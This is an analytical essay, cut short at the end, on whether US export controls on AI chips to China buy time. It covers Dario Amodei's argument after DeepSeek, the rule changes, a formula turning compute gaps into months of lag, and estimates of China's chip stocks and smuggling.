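# Judging AI chip export controls by the time they buy

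## The argument Amodei made after DeepSeek

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Developers use thousands of these chips, many designed by the American company Nvidia, to train AI models and then run them for users. The computing power the chips supply is known as compute. The US government has revised the rules several times, and since January 2026 it has allowed some sales under licence, but the dispute over the policy has changed less than the rules have. Chinese companies keep releasing good models, which critics take as evidence that the controls do not work. Defenders answer that the controls should be judged by how much compute China can gather and how far behind a shortage of it keeps Chinese developers, rather than by whether China produces good models.

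Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made this defence in January 2025, in the week after the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled American technology shares.

### What the rules restricted

The chip controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It also restricted the equipment China would need to make such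 chips itself. Its stated purpose was to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence work and surveillance, and it set no target for how many months ahead American AI should be.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by lowering one number. Nvidia designed its chips for China around the limit on data transfer, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND write in The Wire China that one of these chips, the H800, matched the restricted H100 in performance. They add that the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it.

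The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected this in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It dropped the transfer-rate condition and added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that, according to officials, the new threshold would cover the H800 and a related chip, the A800. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, even if they wanted the chips in another country. CSET pointed out at the time that a Chinese company could still rent controlled chips over the internet from a cloud provider based outside China.

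### Why DeepSeek looked like a refutation

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This cost covers only the official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to that of two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

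On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems in steps. It published the trained parameters of both models for anyone to download. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 3 per cent that day.

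Two days later, Brookings published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). American companies and officials had assumed that advanced models require enormous amounts of compute, and DeepSeek seemed to have managed with a fraction of it. Brookings argued that the controls were ineffective and may even have sped up Chinese engineers by making chips scarce and pushing them toward more efficient methods. The commentary also pointed to a black market in chips and to computing rented abroad. It made its central criticism conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate, though the title omits that condition.

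Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) still makes two parts of the charge, that smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce and that progress depends less and less on raw computing power. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen separated two things that "the controls failed" can mean. He saw some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the inference that high-performance AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

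### Amodei's reply, step by step

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei tries to refute the second inference. He starts from the premise that, other things being equal, models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent.

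Efficiency gains shift the whole curve. A method that gets twice as much from the same compute cuts the cost of the 40 per cent model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei offered a guess, which he described as such, that efficiency gains, including better hardware, were dividing the cost of a given level of performance by about four each year. His team's 2020 estimate, which counted only algorithms, was 1.68. He thinks companies spend the savings on a better model because more capable AI is so valuable. This matters most for policy because, if he is right, cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips.

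Amodei also attributed R1 to the newness of using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. In this method, a model improves by trying problems and receiving a signal for correct answers. Developers were spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million could bring huge gains. For a short time, several companies could therefore produce a good reasoning model if they started from a strong base model. Amodei expected that period to end as spending on reinforcement learning rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

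Amodei considered V3 the real innovation. He said DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, at a much lower cost. He argued that the lower cost was ordinary. On the normal trend, a given level of performance becomes about 4 times cheaper each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models, by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that a developer could have reached V3's level for half the money without new ideas. Multiplying the two factors gives 8, so a training cost one-eighth that of the leading American models of a year earlier would have been on trend.

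Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend holds if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million to train, which is eight times V3's reported cost. He would say only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". The eightfold figure slightly favors his case because it assumes a full year of progress, while he placed the models 7 to 10 months apart. Over that shorter period, a fourfold annual trend gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and doubling it gives 4.5 to 6.3. Sonnet would then have to have cost no more than about $25 million to $35 million, which still fits his description.

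Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, made the same comparison in testimony to Congress, but his figures fit Amodei's argument less well. Fist (2025) estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. He also estimated that Sonnet would have needed around 20,000 H800s for three months and V3 around 2,000. He treated the two models as roughly equal on benchmarks, so Amodei's factor of 2 for quality doesn't apply, and eight months of the trend accounts for a factor of only 2.5. On his numbers, DeepSeek did about four times better than the trend. Fist nevertheless concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend, which seems generous.

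So DeepSeek's engineering may well have been better than Amodei's arithmetic suggests, but it built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google was already using V3's main architectural efficiency, dividing a model into specialised parts, in 2020. Even if DeepSeek beat expectations fourfold, the policy argument still holds if American companies can adopt the same methods and apply them to many more chips.

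Amodei is not neutral. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and the main American model in his comparison is Anthropic's own. Like any American company that buys scarce chips, Anthropic gains when Chinese rivals cannot bid for them. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* describes the futures he presents as a choice between all-powerful AI with American owners and all-powerful AI with Chinese owners. His interest matters most for claims outsiders cannot check, such as Sonnet's exact cost and Anthropic's internal evaluations, and less for the general trend in costs, which other researchers have estimated for themselves.

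### What 50,000 chips implied

V3's training run used about 2,000 chips, but DeepSeek reportedly owned many more. Amodei cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. He guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. The total includes three types of chip, which the export rules treated differently, but there is no breakdown by type.

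| Chip | Position under the rules in January 2025 | What Amodei inferred |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Barred since its release | Any that DeepSeek had must have come through smuggling |
| H800 | Legal under the 2022 rule, barred from October 2023 | Probably shipped before the ban |
| H20 | Still legal; less efficient for training, more efficient for running models | A gap that Washington should close |

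Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. Amodei read the mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting", since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. This is weak evidence, because nobody had published how many of each chip DeepSeek had. If most of the 50,000 were H800s, DeepSeek had lost very little by going without H100s. Lin and Heim give a more convincing account, in which a gap in the first rule allowed DeepSeek to train V3. If Commerce had closed that gap promptly, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, with computational performance 6.7 times worse than the H100's.

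Amodei concedes that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American AI companies. A company with plenty of chips can't show what scarcity does, so V3 neither refutes the controls nor shows that they had held anyone back by the end of 2024. The concession also fits poorly with a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom Fist quotes as saying that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on high-end chips. Perhaps Liang was thinking of the next models.

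### The test he proposed

Amodei judged the export controls by whether China would have the chips to build future AI, rather than by DeepSeek. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might use it to gain military dominance. If it did not, "we'll (at least temporarily) live in a unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies have these models.

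Export controls can let many chips through and still pass this test. Amodei doubted that they were ever meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He thought a trade worth $1 billion could escape notice, but one worth $10 billion would be hard to hide and one worth $100 billion harder still. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips are 5 per cent of a million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues similarly that one advanced model is a single data point, and that the controls should be judged by whether China can sustain an industry that keeps pushing the frontier.

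Amodei never uses the phrase "buying time" in the essay, but several passages support that reading. He writes "at least temporarily" and admits that it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last. He expects the gap in chips to grow with the next generation of computing clusters, and says that Chinese chips will not compete with American ones "any time soon". Elsewhere he argues for much more than a delay. AI systems can eventually help make better AI systems, so a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead".

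The same facts could meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the controls held Chinese developers back by a year, anyone who wanted to buy time would count that as a success. Amodei's fuller argument also requires that the year fall when very powerful AI arrives, and that the leading side then turn it into a lasting advantage. Whether it could do so depends on how much AI can speed up AI research, which chip counts don't measure.

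The delay caused by the controls is also hard to measure. Researchers can measure the lag between an American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model reaching it, but the controls cause only part of that lag, and nobody can observe that part directly. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, a later and more favourable assessment than the institution's 2025 commentary, attributes the Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to both the controls and limited capital.

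### Who asks for time, and who for an advantage

Other defenders of the policy are often grouped with Amodei, but few state a delay standard. Fist told Congress that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind the best American work, and that export controls were "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity in AI. He uses parity as his measure, and does not say how long the obstacle should last or how much of the eight months it explains. His figure also doesn't independently support Amodei's 7 to 10 months, because Fist cites Amodei's essay for the date of Sonnet's training.

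In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, object to new chip sales because the sales would erode America's key advantage. They measure the harm in chips and the American lead in compute, and do not convert either into months. They also allow that the lead would widen anyway if American compute kept growing about threefold a year while exports to China stayed fixed.

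Sanders comes closer to a view about time in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. He says that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, while matching any level already reached takes less and less, so with a shortage of chips, China will probably remain a "fast follower". He expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, but says the controls impose a large "differential cost" in the meantime.

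Others, rather than Amodei, explicitly judged export controls by the time they buy. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the fellows whose views Froman (2025) collected in *DeepSeek*, said that export controls "generally just buy you time to extend technology leadership through investment". Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, told The Cipher Brief much the same, and added that the question is what the United States does with that time. For both men, the controls are only as valuable as the investment they allow time for. This claim is more modest than Amodei's and easier to defend.

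### How the case stood in 2026

Amodei's tone hardened during 2026, but his position changed little. In January, as Washington moved to permit sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, he compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Six days later he published "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Those remedies include chip controls on China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

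Anthropic added to the argument in May by putting a number on the lead it wanted. Its *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls on chips, together with action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In its favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the technology. This is in effect a delay standard. Anthropic also hopes for more than delay, since it expects an advantage in compute to become an advantage in methods and then a durable lead in AI itself.

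Anthropic estimated, with some uncertainty, that the American lead was "at least several months" at the time of writing, and called the controls "incredibly successful". It said Chinese laboratories were close behind because of their talent, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique in a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. The accusation has some merit, because if a defender credits the controls for a long lag and blames loopholes for a short one, no result could count against the policy. Amodei's 2025 test is less open to that objection because he named a quantity, millions of chips, and a date, and outsiders can at least estimate whether China has reached that quantity.

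## How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

Amodei's test is about numbers of chips, but anyone who wants to buy time needs an answer in months. A simple model of a leader and a rival with less compute converts chips into months. It gives the time between the leader training an AI system of a certain quality and the rival matching it.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leader reaches some level of performance with an amount of compute C, while the rival can use only C/R. Better methods then divide the compute needed for that level by a factor g each year, and the rival's own training compute grows by a factor h each year. After t years the level takes C/gᵗ, and the rival has Chᵗ/R. The rival catches up when these amounts are equal, which is when (gh)ᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives:

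lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g × h)

Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the United States had roughly 10 times as much compute as China. This example uses R = 10 and Amodei's guess of 4 for g. If the rival's compute does not grow, h is 1 and the lag is ln(10) ÷ ln(4) years, or about 20 months. If it grows fourfold a year, h is 4 and the lag is ln(10) ÷ ln(16) years, or about 10 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical rate for notable AI models that is close to fourfold, 4.1 times a year.

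| Gap in compute (R) | Lag if the rival's compute stands still | Lag if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 20 months |

Each doubling of the gap adds six months to the lag in the middle column and three in the right-hand column. A loophole that doubles the rival's compute therefore shortens the lead by three to six months, whether the gap was fivefold or fiftyfold. A long lag requires a very large gap, such as 256-fold for a two-year lag when the rival's compute quadruples every year.

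The inputs are rough. A chart in Heim's commentary gives the United States 77 per cent of compute and China 12 per cent. That is a ratio of 6.4 rather than 10, which shortens the lags to 16 and 8 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates g at 4 and 5, but its 95 per cent intervals run from 1 to 10. A rival whose compute stands still would close a tenfold gap in a year if g were 10, and would never close it if g were 1.

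The controls may not cause the whole lag either. *Why America Wins*, an analysis by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. If the higher price were the controls' only effect, they would account for two to four months of the lag. Gregory Allen, in his report for the Washington think tank CSIS, says leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls, and might have been ahead by now without them. On that view, the controls cause all of the lag. We can't use the formula to settle which view is right, because nobody knows what R would have been without the controls.

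The lag can also change over time. A leader that starts with ten times the rival's compute and quadruples its own each year will have 40 times as much after one year if the rival's stays the same. The rival will then need 32 months to match the leader's result, instead of 20. After another year, it will need 44. The lag grows because better methods help both sides, but only the leader also gets more chips. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, R and the lag stay the same.

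### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that both sides get every new method at the same time, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described a disadvantage. In remarks that Heim and Huang quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, he cited a twofold shortfall in computing efficiency and another twofold shortfall in the use of data, so matching results took four times the compute. If those shortfalls come from weaker methods, a tenfold gap in chips acts like a fortyfold one, and the lags become 32 and 16 months. Allen reads a similar remark as describing the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, which would mean the shortfall comes from chips rather than methods.

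Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on pausing AI development, treats copying as a gradual process. The follower does its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader who stopped. Together, these assumptions imply that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Catching up takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap narrows, and the follower must do the rest itself. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but they give a reason to think that compute matters more as a follower gets closer.

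A second simplification is that R compares countries, while individual companies train models. The AI Futures Project put US compute at five times China's but expected a lead of only three to six months. It assumed that China would concentrate 10 per cent of the world's compute in one project, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 per cent. The American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, for which the formula gives a delay of about 3.5 to 6 months if the Chinese project's compute does not grow. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas also argues that China can narrow the gap by concentrating its compute, but he expects this to stop working when a single model needs millions of chips.

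A country can concentrate its chips on a leading model because training one uses only a fraction of the country's compute. Heim compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with fewer lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't build many or sell them cheaply. AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to run models for users, according to Heim and Huang, so a Chinese company could match an American model and still be unable to serve nearly as many people. The shortage continues after the model arrives, and Heim and Huang expect it to hinder uses that need a great deal of computing, such as mass surveillance, and to matter less where one user needs one model.

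The value of g probably also varies with scale. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and, adding estimates from other studies, could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They attribute most of the remainder to changes that bring larger gains as compute grows. The largest was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

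A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is a factor of 2.5 a year, and a hundredfold gain is a factor of 1.5. Chinese laboratories work at far larger scales than these experiments, so 1.5 is not an estimate for them. But a rival whose compute stopped growing would probably gain less from new methods than the formula assumes, so the 20-month estimate is more likely to be too short than too long.

### Efficiency gains help the leader too

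Cheaper training helps the side with fewer chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect. A given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. In their example, a large investor reaches a new capability first and has something better by the time a company with a moderate budget, and later an individual, can reach it.

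DeepSeek's methods show both effects. By Tim Fist's figures, DeepSeek beat the cost trend by a factor of about four. Under the formula, that advantage would have been worth six months to a year if DeepSeek had kept its methods secret. But it published nearly all of them, and Allen reports that American companies were already using them on their much larger stocks of chips. A published efficiency gain lets a rival match existing models sooner, but the gap opens again when the leader applies the same gain to its next model.

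There are exceptions. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. If a leader releases a model's parameters or has them stolen, a rival's compute also hardly matters for reaching that model's level. However, leading companies increasingly keep their best methods private and have raised their spending faster than everyone else, both of which widen the gap.

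### Why the controls act late

An export ban stops a country from buying chips but does not remove the ones it already has. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, before the controls began. When it released R1, Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang wrote that hardware controls "operate with a time lag" and expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to upgrade or expand.

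Suppose two countries start with equal compute, and controls then limit one to doubling its compute each year while the other quadruples its own. With g still at 4, the slower country will need four months to match what the faster one trains after one year, eight months for what it trains after two, and a year for what it trains after three. Observers can confirm that one-year lag only when the slower country catches up, four years after the controls began.

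So a short lag in the early years doesn't show whether the controls work, but a prediction made in advance can help us judge them. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security expected the effect to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the Hopper generation, spread through data centres outside China. Rhodium expected Blackwell to dominate there by 2026. By that timetable, DeepSeek's models of 2024 and January 2025 came too early to be a fair test, and Chinese models from 2026 onward are a better one.

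### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Brookings suggested in 2025 that the controls could backfire by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. For that to happen, the added efficiency has to make up for the missing chips. Suppose China would have had half of America's compute without controls and has a tenth with them. Its engineers then need a fivefold gain that they would not otherwise have found and that American companies cannot copy. DeepSeek's fourfold gain would fall a little short even if scarcity caused all of it, and American companies can copy it because DeepSeek published it.

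Ashley Lin and Heim reply in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that scarcity also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how far they can scale up what they find. They argue that if less compute produced better ideas, startups with few chips would lead the field. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek needed its large clusters to discover how to manage with less compute. Allen adds that DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, was preoccupied with computing efficiency before the controls existed.

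The best evidence on discovery counts against this reply. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, and the team behind the original Transformer trained all its models on one machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

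These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the work of checking that a method still works in a large model. That checking can matter. Gundlach and colleagues recount that an influential early set of rules for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong partly because its experiments were too small. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, still a small fraction of what DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025.

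Barnett's findings weaken the claim that the controls deprive Chinese research of ideas, but they do not show that scarcity produces more ideas. In the formula, the controls probably work through R and leave g much as it was. The objection still has some force in the long run. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing. Researchers without that growth might look for methods that suit small scale, and American companies would gain less from copying those.

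Allen also replies that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so those it did not sell to China went mostly to American customers. This is true, but it adds at most a month to the delay. If a leader has 10 units of compute and a rival has 1, moving one unit from the leader to the rival leaves the leader with 4.5 times the rival's compute, while giving the rival a newly made unit leaves the leader with 5 times as much.

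### What the time is worth

The largest claim made for a delay is that it could become permanent. Anthropic expects this because more compute allows more experiments, and AI models will run more and more of them. Gan's scenario illustrates why timing would then matter so much. AI takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, but half of that progress comes in the last three months. A rival that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished.

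How far the loop can run depends on compute. The AI Futures Project modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, and found that progress became only 25 times faster because researchers still had to wait for chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until developers have the training compute to use them. Such limits make a sudden runaway less likely, but they are a poor argument for selling more chips because they also make chips more valuable to whoever has them.

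Allen doubts that even the strictest controls could keep America more than one or two years ahead. The formula also suggests a short lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. With g at 4, an elevenfold gap gives a lead of at least a year only if Chinese training compute grows by a factor of no more than 2.75 a year. If it does not grow at all, the lead is 21 months. A 24-month lead would therefore require something besides chip controls, such as keeping methods secret and stopping distillation.

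A few months can still be useful for defence. Pilz and colleagues point to the period after a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability and before others acquire it, when the leader's own model can help find and repair weaknesses. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. The company reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. The lead doesn't have to be permanent, but someone has to do the repairs. This approach also suits software better than biology, where a more capable model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped design.

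Apart from their value for defence, the benefits of the controls depend heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) argues for looser controls because, if progress has levelled off, a delay of a few years brings no decisive advantage, while American suppliers lose the largest chip market to Chinese ones. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, reaches a similar view from history. He found that earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes even one decade, the controls bring less benefit and do more harm by pushing China towards its own chips. The AI Futures Project, which wants the controls enforced much more strictly, agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s.

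Ding's argument has held up better than Brookings's February 2026 claim that AI scaling seemed to have stalled. Mythos Preview followed within two months, and progress has not levelled off since. Adoption can still be slow even when models improve fast, although finding software flaws seems to need little of the reorganisation that slowed the adoption of electricity.

Amodei forecast AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and as of December 2026 that window has a year left. No public model has reached that level yet, but the forecast looks less extravagant than it did in January 2025. Ding accuses Anthropic of quietly moving the date to 2028. Anthropic wrote in May that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. If they arrive several years later, the controls will have to hold for longer, against a Chinese chip industry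 that has had more time to grow.

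## How many chips China has obtained

Amodei's test was whether China would have millions of chips when very powerful AI arrived, and he was writing about the chips behind a single company's most advanced AI. By the fullest public count, Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s around the start of 2026, roughly a fifth of what the United States had. That total is already in the millions, but many Chinese companies share it, and more than a third of it is in other countries.

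### Counting from both ends

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a ChinaTalk article by Zakaria, adds up the chips China has obtained from four sources, measured in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, while the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15.

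| Source of chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports comes mostly from company sales and is fairly reliable. The estimates for smuggling and rental required much more guesswork. Zakaria gave each unknown a range of plausible values, ran a simulation that picked randomly from those ranges many thousands of times, and reported the middle result. News of a single smuggling case raised the estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent.

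In a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimated the number of chips from the work they do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar uses would keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training raises the number to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million.

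The match with Zakaria's total depends on Corvino's assumption that 20 per cent of the chips are working. The same method gives 5.6 million chips if the share is 10 per cent and 1.9 million if it is 30 per cent. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes many of them. Dividing only the working chips by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million.

The unit measures a chip's speed on paper, which can differ from its performance in practice. Zakaria counts Huawei's best chip in wide use, the Ascend 910C, as 77 per cent of an H100. But McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the chip performed only 60 per cent as well. The H20, by contrast, counts for little in this unit, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running models.

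Zakaria cites an estimate that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. About 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). That share is about 15 million H100-equivalents, which is 5.3 times China's total, or between 3 and 8 times across Zakaria's range. By the formula, a fivefold gap means a lag of 7 to 14 months.

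The gap has probably widened since. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group. If the world's total stock has kept pace, it will be about 50 million by the end of 2026, with about 37 million in the United States. China would need 7 million to keep the same ratio.

Nothing suggests that China has bought nearly that many. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s had entered mainland China under the year's new licences by November. He had forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as the closely related B200 does, that is 800,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million.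 Even if China had bought all 800,000, the American lead would have grown to about tenfold.

He had expected H200s to supply 60 per cent of the total, or about 480,000 chips. If everything else went as he forecast, China acquired only about 360,000 H100-equivalents, just below the bottom of his forecast interval. Extra smuggling may have made up part of the difference.

### Why so few H200s arrived

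Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department started requiring a licence for them. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the far more powerful H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, and a rule of 13 January 2026 let the Bureau of Industry and Security approve them case by case. The rule capped exports of each chip at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS calculated that China could therefore buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, over twice what it would make itself that year. The Institute for Progress put the limit at up to a million, which it said was four times Chinese production. The two think tanks roughly agree about the exports, but CNAS's figure for Chinese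 production is more than 50% higher.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales to China would have cut that advantage to less than seven times. The United States would also have lost some compute, because the H200 uses the same scarce memory as the B200. The institute calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s.

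Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January. American regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). But Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter China, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Nvidia made about 250,000 more, paused production in March while it waited for Beijing's decision, and restarted later that month. Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. If Grunewald is right, fewer than 5 per cent of the licensed chips arrived.

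For much of 2026, Beijing limited legal imports more tightly than Washington did, so defenders of the controls can't count all of China's shortage that year as a success for American policy. McGuire had called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That now looks less likely, because Beijing has since turned away most of the better chips it was offered.

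### Smuggling past $10 billion

The total value of the smuggled chips has probably passed $10 billion, the scale that Amodei expected to be hard to hide.

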